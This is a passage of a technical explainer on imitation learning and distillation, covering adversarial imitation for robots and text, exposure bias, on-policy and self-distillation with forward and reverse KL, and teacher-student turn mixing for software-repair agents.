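$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + \frac{\text{Reg}_\pi}{N} + T\,\frac{\text{Reg}_f}{N}$$

The argument is similar to the one for DAgger. The average gap between the learner and the expert under the true cost is no larger than the gap under the single cost function that makes it largest in hindsight. Since the discriminator has low regret, the average gap under the functions it picked is nearly that large. The learner did about as well as the expert under those functions, so the gap under the true cost must also be small.

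This lets the learner concentrate its search near the expert's behaviour, for example by starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations. In the example with a million sequences, a learner that starts one step before the end of the expert's run has only two actions to compare. Once it has learned the last step, it can start one step earlier, and so on. FILTER, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, uses such resets. Resets are easy in a simulator, but no one can put a real car back in the middle of a bend at 60 miles per hour.

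Ren and colleagues propose two methods that don't need resets in the real environment. HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation) mixes the expert's recorded steps with the learner's during reinforcement learning, so the learner always has examples of how to earn a high reward. HyPER (Hybrid Policy Emulation with Resets) also learns a model that predicts the next state, and the learner practices inside that model, where it can start from any state.

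On the walking tasks with random actions mixed in, both methods reached the expert's level with less practice than the alternatives, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. HyPER used 150,000 real steps, while the others had a million.

In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a large maze. None of the earlier interactive methods earned any reward, so plain cloning beat them. A learner has to reach a state that looks like the expert's before the reward can guide it, and in a large maze it may never reach one by chance. HyPE made some progress but didn't catch up with cloning until the researchers also let it reset to the expert's states. HyPER overtook cloning without real resets, and it needed about a tenth as much practice to match cloning as HyPE with resets did.

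### Planning a way back

Instead of training a policy to have the right reaction ready, a robot can work out how to recover when it gets into trouble. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, take this approach. Their system, SAILOR, starts with an ordinary cloned diffusion policy and adds three learned parts:

- A *world model* predicts what will happen if the robot carries out a plan.
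- A *reward model* scores how much each predicted state looks like the expert's. It is a discriminator, trained on demonstrations and the robot's own attempts.
- A *critic* estimates the total score after the end of the plan.

At each step, the cloned policy proposes a plan of $k = 8$ actions. SAILOR then looks for a correction $\Delta$ to that plan that maximises the predicted score

$$\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} \gamma^h\, \text{RM}(z_{t+h}) + \gamma^k\, V(z_{t+k})$$

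where $z$ is a predicted state, RM the reward model and $V$ the critic. It tries 256 random corrections in the world model, concentrates on the region around the best ones, and repeats this six times. The robot carries out only the first action of the corrected plan before planning again.

The cloned policy makes the first attempts alone, using about a fifth of the practice budget. The whole system then practises, and its learned parts keep training on its latest attempts. From time to time, the planner chooses an action for each of the recent states, and the cloned policy trains on those actions. This is a DAgger update with the planner in place of the expert.

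Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door, stacking blocks and putting a peg upright. It beat the cloned diffusion policy on every task, with every number of demonstrations they tried. On three tasks they also gave the cloned policy up to 200 demonstrations, roughly five to ten times as many as SAILOR had. Its success rate levelled off after about 100 demonstrations and stayed below SAILOR's. A version that used a discriminator's reward to retrain the diffusion policy directly, with no world model, couldn't match SAILOR even with five times as much practice.

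A planner that searches hard enough might find plans that the reward model scores highly but that don't accomplish the task. Jain and colleagues tested for this by letting the planner try up to eight times as many corrections per step as in training, and performance didn't drop.

SAILOR also practised for 500,000 steps on each of the tasks where it was compared with 200 demonstrations, which makes the comparison less one-sided than it sounds. That is between 1,250 and 3,300 attempts if each runs to the maximum length. In a simulator they take only computing time, but on a real robot somebody would have to put the bread or the cereal box back after each one, and 200 demonstrations might be less work. Still, the experiments show that a robot can learn to recover from many of its mistakes without anyone showing it how, in tasks where more demonstrations had stopped helping.

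### Adversarial imitation for text

A language model can practice easily, so needing a lot of interaction matters less. The discriminator compares the model's responses with the reference texts. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that a popular method, *self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), already fits this description. In SPIN, a model learns to prefer the reference answers to those it wrote in the previous round. The paper treats a whole response as a single action, since adding tokens to a text involves no real dynamics. This simplifies the analysis, but a single score for a response doesn't show at which token it began to go wrong.

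A program that checks final answers can reward a model for solving a problem, but it accepts any correct solution, however strangely written. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) therefore combines such a checker with a discriminator that learns to tell the model's solutions from human ones. Of the model's attempts, the discriminator trains only on those that pass the check, so it has to find differences other than wrong answers. If it were trained on all the attempts, it could identify many of them by their mistakes alone, and its score would mostly repeat the checker's result.

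The training recipe also addresses GAIL's well-known instability. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps so that the language model doesn't begin by learning from random scores. Its training data includes older responses alongside recent ones, because if the discriminator forgets the model's earlier habits, they can come back. It also scores selected features of a response instead of the raw text, so training won't correct any difference from human writing that those features leave out.

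## How are language models trained on their own outputs with a teacher's help?

The learners in the previous section had no expert to query, but a language model (the student) can often learn from a stronger one (the teacher). Having the teacher judge text that the student writes takes more computation than training on finished texts, so whether it's worthwhile depends on how much drift needs correcting.

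### How large is exposure bias?

In text generation, covariate shift is called *exposure bias*. It results from ordinary training, known as *teacher forcing*, in which the model only ever continues text that someone else wrote. (The "teacher" here is the reference text, not a second model.) Many researchers assumed that when a model continues its own text, errors build up and distort the text more and more.

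In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether errors build up when a language model continues its own text. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article it hadn't seen. The next 20 to 60 words came from either the article or the model, and the model then wrote 20 more. If errors build up, those last 20 words should be clearly better after the article's text, and the advantage should grow with the length of the opening.

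The advantage was tiny and didn't grow. It was about 1% or less on automatic measures of quality and variety. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the model's writing 3.74 after 20 real words and 3.72 after 20 of its own. With 60 words, the ratings were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of how well the new words fitted the opening differed by about 3%, but a worse opening is also harder to fit.

The model even recovered from openings much worse than its own. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a real opening, one quality score fell by 6 to 9%, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing.

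These results are good evidence against the idea that errors must always accumulate, but the task made errors easy to recover from. An invented biography still reads like a biography after a wrong date, but a wrong sign in a calculation would be harder to recover from. The test also misses some kinds of bad model. He and colleagues admit that a model that ignored all earlier words would pass it easily.

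A much less forgiving case appears in Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*. They studied *quantisation*, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with less precision, here under three bits each instead of 16. This wrecked the models. Training on fixed texts, with the original model as the teacher, repaired some abilities much better than others. The table shows averages for three small models from the Qwen3 family at two levels of precision:

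| Task | Typical length of the original model's answer | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | nothing to write | 86% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 130 tokens | 56% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 130 tokens | 59% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 410 tokens | 27% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC23) | 3,200 tokens | 16% |

Tasks with longer answers also tend to be harder, so the table doesn't prove that drift is the cause. The answers themselves are better evidence. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the smallest compressed model hit the length limit 95% of the time, compared with 27% for the original, and 70% of its answers ended in a repeating loop, compared with 12%. The two models stopped at similar rates for the first few dozen tokens. Exposure bias can therefore be severe when a model makes many small errors and the task requires a long, exact answer.

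### An early remedy with the wrong goal

Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling* in 2015. It replaces some of the earlier tokens in the training text with the model's own predictions, and replaces more of them as training goes on. The model therefore trains on text that contains its own mistakes. But it still has to predict the next token of the reference text, even if that token no longer makes sense after the replacements.

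Suppose half of all texts are "salt pepper" and the other half are "bread butter". Teacher forcing teaches the model to start with either "salt" or "bread", and then to write the word that belongs with it. Now suppose the reference is "salt pepper", but scheduled sampling replaces "salt" with the model's own choice, "bread". The model then learns to write "pepper" after "bread". If a fraction $r$ of the first words are real, the best possible prediction under this training is

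$$P(\text{butter} \mid \text{bread}) = r + \frac{1-r}{2}$$

If half the first words are real, a perfectly fitted model writes "bread pepper" a quarter of the times it starts with "bread". If none are real, it ignores the first word when choosing the second. Ferenc Huszár pointed out in 2015 that the method is inconsistent, meaning that it leads to the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. DAgger avoids this problem because its expert gives a new label for the state the learner reached.

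Teacher forcing has the right goal despite its faults. He et al. show that its loss, summed over a text, is smallest when the model produces whole texts with the same probabilities as the source of the data. Exposure bias arises because models fit those probabilities imperfectly; a model that matched them would generate text statistically the same as the text it trained on.

### One step of on-policy distillation

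On-policy distillation supplies the new labels that scheduled sampling lacks. In the version from Thinking Machines, a training step works like this:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a response. The computer stores the probability that the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher processes the same response and gives its own probability for each of those tokens, based on everything before it. The teacher doesn't write anything, so this takes only one pass through the text.
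3. Each token $y_t$ gets the score $A_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the response so far.
4. Training raises the student's probability for tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative ones.

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$. If the student gives it 20% and the teacher 60%, the score is about $+1.1$. The next step uses new responses from the updated student.

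Each token's score covers only that token, not its effect on later ones. DAgger makes the same simplification, since in each round it treats the states the learner reached as given. Thinking Machines tried taking later tokens into account and saw no improvement. Because the scores don't depend on how the response ends, training can also use unfinished responses.

One of the company's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student does the arithmetic correctly but doesn't account for the ice melting. The tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning get the worst scores. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because the teacher would also have written it after that reasoning. A reward for correct answers would be the same for every token in the response.

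### Forward and reverse KL

The score in step 3 is connected to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It isn't symmetrical, so it comes in two forms:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_T(v) \ln \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

The sums run over all tokens $v$ that could come next. Both are zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights the differences by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL by the student's.

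Take the sentence "Would you like a cup of" and a vocabulary of three tokens. One student spreads its probability too widely, while the other has settled on tea:

| | tea | coffee | gravel | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Wide student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

For the wide student, the forward sum is $0.49 \ln\frac{0.49}{0.30} + 0.49 \ln\frac{0.49}{0.30} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.40} \approx 0.24 + 0.24 - 0.06 = 0.42$. The reverse sum is $0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.49} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.49} + 0.40 \ln\frac{0.40}{0.02} \approx -0.15 - 0.15 + 1.20 = 0.90$.

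Forward KL is lower for the wide student, because it heavily penalises a student that almost never offers coffee. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow one, because it mainly penalises offering gravel. If a small student can't match the teacher everywhere, training with forward KL therefore tends to make it cover everything the teacher might write, along with outputs in between that the teacher is unlikely to write, whereas training with reverse KL tends to concentrate it on one kind of output that the teacher is likely to write.

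The score in step 3, averaged over the tokens the student might choose, is exactly minus the reverse KL. Training can therefore reduce the reverse KL using only one probability from the teacher per position. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that this worked about as well as comparing the two models on the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Comparing them on only the most likely token was clearly worse and made training unstable.

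At any single position in a text, either forward or reverse KL can be calculated, no matter who wrote the text so far. Only the choice of text determines which states the student trains on, and so whether those states include its own mistakes. People often equate reverse KL with on-policy training and forward KL with off-policy training. This makes sense for whole responses, where reverse KL averages over the student's texts and forward KL over the teacher's.

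Thinking Machines credits two 2023 papers as the work it builds on. MiniLLM, by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, uses reverse KL on the student's responses. GKD (Generalized Knowledge Distillation), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, instead has separate settings for the share of training text that the student writes and for the divergence, which can be forward KL, reverse KL or a blend of the two.

The method of estimating the divergence also matters. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a student on its own text with forward KL, but included only the teacher's most likely tokens in the calculation to save memory. The student's average score on three mathematics tests fell from 41% to 1%, whereas with reverse KL it rose to 47%. They attribute the collapse to the missing tokens, so the result doesn't show that forward KL is bad for on-policy training.

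### Scores and costs

The team behind Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared two ways of improving a small model that had already learned from a teacher's responses. Thinking Machines quotes the results:

| Training | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
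| then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores for a tenth of the computing time. However, the 1,800 hours don't include the cost of making the teacher.

Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment in October 2025. An 8-billion-parameter student first trained on 400,000 responses from a larger model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, with 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70%. The company estimated that continued off-policy distillation would need about two million prompts to reach the same score.

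From this it calculated that off-policy training took 9 times as many arithmetic operations as on-policy distillation if the teacher's responses already existed, and 30 times as many if someone had to generate them. With existing responses, off-policy training took an estimated 18 times as many GPU hours, a measure that reflects the teacher's ability to score many tokens in parallel.

The two million prompts are an extrapolation from a trend, not an experiment. The ratios also seem to leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. The amounts listed for off-policy training are four times the compute for that first stage, which matches the 1.6 million *additional* prompts. With the first stage included, the ratio of 9 falls to about 3.4 and the ratio of 30 to about 4.4. On-policy distillation still takes much less compute, but it replaces only the later part of training.

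In a cleaner comparison, the company trained an untrained student with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original student. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than ten steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Part of this reduction comes from the teacher's denser feedback, but reinforcement learning first had to find the successful strategy that the copy then learned.

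On-policy distillation can also restore skills that other training has damaged. After Thinking Machines trained a model on internal company documents, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The company then used on-policy distillation on ordinary chat prompts, with the original model as the teacher. The score rose to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge.

Training on their own outputs with a teacher's help also improved the compressed models. For the smallest one, Chen and colleagues cut the share of looping answers on MATH-500 from 70% to 17% and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original model's 27.2%. Across four models and two levels of precision, the compressed models' MATH-500 scores rose from an average of 35% of the original models' scores to 70%. The method also rewards correct answers, so the gains can't all be attributed to the teacher.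 But equally long training on fixed texts achieved much less, which suggests that training on the model's own text was important.

### When the teacher's advice stops helping

As Song and Zheng warn, a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

Li and colleagues took a student's answers to mathematics problems, chose those longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and had the teacher try to finish them. The teacher's chance of getting the answer right was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Answers this long may come from problems on which the student was already lost, so the teacher's advantage could shrink more slowly on other problems. Still, a teacher that can't rescue an answer probably has little to teach at that point.

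Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this problem *reversed exposure bias*. They report that teachers give the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student does. This is weak evidence on its own, because it's true on average for any two models that differ. The average gap in log-probability is the reverse KL, which is never negative. They also report that as the response gets longer, a teacher's predictions on the student's text differ more from its predictions on its own text, which fits Li and colleagues' results better.

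One remedy lets the student make small mistakes but stops it before its reasoning goes too far wrong. It checks the probability the teacher assigns to each reasoning step, and sets a lower limit where the teacher's own predictions are uncertain. If a step falls below the limit, the teacher takes over from just before the point where the probability dropped most sharply. The training text contains the student's mistake, a transition, and the teacher's correction. Ordinary fine-tuning on this text shows the student how to recover, without the teacher ever having to continue from nonsense. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

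Late feedback may be nearly useless even when early feedback is good. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small student learned about as much from scores on the first 30% of each response as from scores on all of it. Scores on the last 30% taught it almost nothing. Poor advice late in the text would explain this, but so would the fact that early decisions shape everything after them. The method in the paper gives less weight to later tokens:

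$$w_t = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t} |A_k|}{\sum_{k<T} |A_k|}$$

Here $A_k$ is the score of token $k$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the first four of five scores have sizes 1, 0, 3 and 1, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, with the largest drop after the big disagreement at the third token. For one 4-billion-parameter student, the weighting mainly sped up learning, raising its AIME 2025 score by 6.9 points after ten training steps but by only 1.7 at the end.

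Limiting the length of the student's responses also works. Li and colleagues got the best results with limits of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable late on. The student's predictions became erratic first at the end of its responses, then closer to the beginning. This suggests that training may also be unstable for tasks that need very long answers and for software agents that act over many steps.

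Training can go wrong from the first token if the student is weak. If the student writes a token that it gave a 20% chance and the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance, the token's score is about $-12$, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. On hard problems, most of what the student writes may also be too poor to learn from.

Xing and colleagues therefore apply the usual score to each token only with probability $\min(\pi_T/\pi_\theta,\, 1)$. The token with a teacher probability of 5% and a student probability of 50% gets that score one time in ten. For the remaining tokens, training uses forward KL on the teacher's most likely alternatives, which shows the student what to write instead. Their full method also lets the student continue from beginnings the teacher wrote. On the same three mathematics tests, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the average score from 41.3% to 46.8%,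 and treating the two groups of tokens differently raised it to 49.9%.

### A better teacher on paper

Li and colleagues show that a student can learn more from a teacher with slightly lower scores. They tried two teachers for the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. One was a copy of the student that had been through further reinforcement learning, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family with slightly higher scores. The student recovered over 80% of the difference in scores when it learned from the copy, but it learned nothing from the larger model.

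They then reversed the experiment, making the improved copy the student and the larger model, which still scored slightly higher, its teacher. The student lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Nearly the same thing happened when the teacher was the student's own earlier version.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' way of reasoning rather than its quality. The larger and smaller models had learned from the same data, so at each point in the student's text they gave high probability to nearly the same tokens. The larger model scored higher because of its size, which a student can't copy. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing text that the teacher gives high probability. Even if that is true, such text isn't always an improvement.

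Training can also go badly when the teacher and student reason too differently. Two 4-billion-parameter teachers had similar scores, but the one whose likely tokens overlapped more with the student's produced better results. The two teachers' overlap with the student became similar later in training, but the gap in the student's results remained. The share of tokens that were among the 16 most likely for both models rose from about 72% to over 91% in successful runs but hardly changed in failed ones.

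Li and colleagues propose two ways to bring the student and teacher models closer together. In the first, the student trains on 200,000 of the teacher's responses and then on its own responses. This gave better final scores than on-policy training alone. The second uses prompts like those from the teacher's training. Even rewording the instructions to match helped, but using only problems from the teacher's training made the student's answers less varied.

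The Qwen3 team, Thinking Machines, and Chen and colleagues were already using the first remedy. On-policy distillation is usually a second stage after off-policy training, much as DAgger starts from a cloned policy.

### The case for staying off-policy

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* that if off-policy training is needed anyway, a better version of it might be enough. On text that the teacher wrote, they compare *soft labels*, which give the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, with *hard labels*, which give only the token the teacher chose. A mixture of both worked better than soft labels alone, even though soft labels contain more information.

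The mixture made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text, but the hard labels reduced exposure bias by more than they worsened this fit, which accounts for the improvement. Wang and colleagues measure exposure bias as the student's mismatch with the teacher on the student's own text minus its mismatch on the teacher's text. Laskey and colleagues split the error the same way for robots.

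Their explanation is that text contains "bridges", where one wrong token can ruin the rest (such as the plus or minus sign in an equation), and "gardens", where several tokens will do (such as "great" or "excellent"). Hard labels make the student more decisive, which is safer on bridges, while soft labels preserve variety in gardens. One of their methods weights the soft label by 1 minus the teacher's highest token probability, so the weight is 1% when that probability is 99%, and 80% when it is 20%.

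A student with 3 billion parameters averaged 52.5% on four reasoning tests with hard labels, 51.9% with soft labels, 53.6% with a fixed mixture and 55.2% with the paper's best method. The fixed mixture also beat on-policy distillation by 1.43% on average and used 9.7 times less compute per training step, because the student didn't have to generate any text.

This is compatible with the savings that Thinking Machines reports, because this ratio compares the compute used per step, while theirs compare the compute needed to reach a certain score. A method that uses more compute per step can still use less overall if it needs few steps. The comparison with on-policy distillation also covers only one pair of models, on tests with fairly short answers, where drift has less time to build up. Wang and colleagues also found that mixed labels improve on-policy distillation. Their result is a good reason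 to try better labels first, but it doesn't justify avoiding the student's own text.

### A model that teaches itself

All these methods need a teacher that is better than the student in some way, but often only demonstrations are available. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a separate teacher by using the same model as both teacher and student. The model gets the question in both roles, but only as the teacher does it also get an expert's answer.

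The student writes a response, and the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at each position of that response, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. The teacher is instructed to treat the expert's answer as an example and respond in its own words instead of just repeating it. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. In theory the method should use reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice.

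Why should this work? In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving far from the current policy $\pi_k$, the best new policy is proportional to $\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y,x)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model behaves like this best policy once it has seen a demonstration $c$. Solving for the reward, and dropping constants that don't affect training, gives

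$$r(y, x, c) = \ln \pi(y \mid x, c) - \ln \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

A response earns a high reward if the model is more likely to produce it when given the demonstration. Nobody has to write a reward function, and unlike GAIL, the method doesn't require training a discriminator.

The assumption holds only if the model makes good use of examples. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% after seeing a demonstration for each. With the demonstrations, its answers also stayed closer to its usual behaviour than those of a model fine-tuned on them (a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26). Self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it did 4 points better at 7 billion parameters and 7 points better at 14 billion.

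In another test, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, required it to use these facts without a direct cue:

| Training | All details right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| More training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
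| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| None, but with the right article supplied | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation also suits demonstrations that leave out the reasoning. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on short medical answers lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% because the model learned to reason less, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. On the tool task, a student trained on texts written by the teacher did worse than one trained on its own texts with the same teacher's help, so the improvement doesn't come only from having a good teacher. Self-distillation also preserved more of the model's earlier skills than fine-tuning did, but it took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long.

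Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, independently developed the same idea for mathematics, where the teacher sees a worked solution. Their gains were smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.0% on four competitions before training, 50.0% after fine-tuning on the solutions, 51.3% after reinforcement learning and 52.2% after self-distillation. The main advantage of self-distillation over reinforcement learning was that it required less generated text, with one response of up to 2,000 tokens per problem instead of eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each.

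### Does the answer leak?

A teacher that has seen the solution has information the student lacks. Suppose the question asks for the slope of a curve, the answer is 14, and the student begins its response with "The answer is". The teacher will strongly favor "14" as the next word. The student might learn to calculate the slope, or it might learn to guess without calculating. This is a version of the problem that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which an expert can see into the boxes and its imitator can't. Training on the student's own text helps only if the student can work out the information the teacher has.

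Shenfeld and colleagues report that students sometimes pick up opening phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, although the students' prompts contain no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss mostly fixes this, but the researchers call it a makeshift solution. They also read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found them all valid, though this doesn't show that the student reasons the same way.

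Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CV-OPD*, looked for leaks in models that answer questions about images. In an earlier method, Vision-OPD, the teacher sees an enlarged view of the part of the image that contains the answer, while the student sees the whole image. Wang, Lin and colleagues blacked out that part and tested the student. It should have done no better than the original model, but it scored 43.5%, compared with 42.4% for the original. When they covered the same part with random noise, the student scored 48.7% and the original model 42.9%.

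The test has 191 questions, so these gaps amount to 2 correct answers when the area was black and 11 when noise hid the evidence. With the image intact, training had added 14. Because most of the improvement remained under noise, the student may have learned a shortcut, but the experiment is too small and inconsistent to show how much the student relies on one.

To discourage such shortcuts, Wang and colleagues add a second teacher that is given an irrelevant part of the image. They train the student to move towards the first teacher's predictions and away from the second's. This raised the average score on six visual tests from 75.9% to 78.2%. *iSDFT* (2026) takes a more general approach and limits how far the student follows a teacher that has been given the demonstration, so the teacher provides a direction but the student doesn't have to copy it completely.

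## How much should the teacher steer while an agent practises long tasks?

A software agent works in *turns*, in each of which the language model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search or an edit, and the environment returns the result. Fixing a bug can take dozens of turns. A weak student working alone may spend most of them in the wrong file, and advice on how to continue may teach it little if the run can no longer succeed. If the teacher takes every turn, most runs stay on course, but the student never encounters the consequences of its own mistakes.

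Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, express this dilemma as a bound. Ideally, training would compare the student with perfect advice on the histories that its own behaviour leads to, a history being everything the agent has done and seen so far. In practice the advice comes from a fallible teacher, and the histories come from whichever model was acting. The difference between the ideal loss and the actual one is at most

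$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\, 2B\,\mathrm{TV}\big(d^{\,t}_{\text{student}},\, \rho_t\big) + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho_t}\, \epsilon_t(h) \Big]$$

Each step is a turn, and $\rho_t$ is the distribution of training histories at turn $t$. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\epsilon_t(h)$ is the error from using the teacher's advice on history $h$ instead of perfect advice. The first term is zero if the student acts alone, but the teacher then has to advise on histories it would never have produced itself. If the teacher acts alone, the second term is probably small and the first is large. Researchers disagree about how quickly a teacher's advice gets worse as the student drifts, and the bound doesn't show this.

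### Two ways to share a run

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two compromises between teacher and student control on software repair. In *turn mixing*, a weighted random draw before each turn determines whether the teacher or the student acts. In the *student-first* scheme, which follows AggreVaTe's sampling, the student acts for a random number of turns and the teacher finishes the run. Both schemes, like DAgger, train the student on the teacher's labels for every state the run visits.

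Suppose a program crashes when it reads an empty file. The fault is in `reader.py`, but the bug report mentions exporting. Two short runs might go like this:

| Turn | Turn mixing | Teacher's label | Student first | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher searches for the error message | same | Student opens `export.py` | search for the error message |
| 2 | Student opens `export.py` | open `reader.py` | Student adds a check to `export.py` | open `reader.py` |
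| 3 | Teacher opens `reader.py` | same | Student runs the tests, which fail | undo the edit |
| 4 | Student adds a check with a typo | add the check correctly | Teacher undoes the edit and finds `reader.py` | same |
| 5 | Teacher fixes the typo and runs the tests | same | Teacher adds the check to `reader.py` | same |
| 6 | Teacher submits the patch | same | Teacher runs the tests and submits | same |

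With turn mixing, the student learns what to do just after a wrong step. In a student-first run, the student's mistakes build up further, so the labels also show how to undo a wrong edit.

In the experiments, the teacher took every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the last three. At 60%, the student has a 6% chance of taking any given three turns in a row, so turn mixing rarely produces long stretches where the student acts alone. In the student-first scheme, the student could lead for up to 40 turns, and long leads became more common as training went on. Each round trained only on a new batch of 512 runs, minus those that ended without a valid patch, whereas DAgger also reuses data from earlier rounds.

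### Results on software repair

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised in code. The students trained on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bugs with tests, and Li, Qiang and colleagues held back another 100. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source projects, and 466 of the reports ran on the researchers' system. An agent solves a task if its patch passes the tests.

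| Training | 4B, held-out tasks | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held-out tasks | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the teacher's runs | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| Student first | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
| Turn mixing | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

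Turn mixing came first in every column, but the margins are small. On the held-out set, the 4B student's lead over on-policy distillation is one point, which is a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, the leads are about 18 tasks at 4B and 17 at 8B, and each of these scores has a standard error of about two percentage points from the choice of tasks alone. Turn mixing probably has a real advantage over on-policy distillation, since the order is the same at both model sizes, but how large it is remains uncertain. Its lead over the student-first scheme is smaller, at 12 or 13 tasks.

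Two of the baselines also trained on less data. Reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks, chosen for moderate difficulty, so its low score is weak evidence of how it would do with all 2,338. The imitation baseline kept only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, whereas turn mixing started from 2,560 runs and accepted any valid patch. A separate comparison gives the 4B students equal amounts of training data, which is fairer. With the largest amount, turn mixing solved 26 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while imitation solved 19, down from a peak of 20 with less data.

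The same comparison shows the weak-start problem. The untrained 4B student submitted a patch in only 52% of its runs, so many early runs in on-policy distillation ended without one. After about 3,000 training samples, on-policy distillation solved 13 of the 100 tasks and turn mixing solved 20, but the gap narrowed with more data.

Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured drift directly. They let each 4B student attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks alone and computed the reverse KL from the teacher, averaged over the tokens of those runs. Under imitation, this divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With either kind of mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Covariate shift and overfitting to 684 runs could each explain the rise, and they are hard to separate without a larger imitation dataset.

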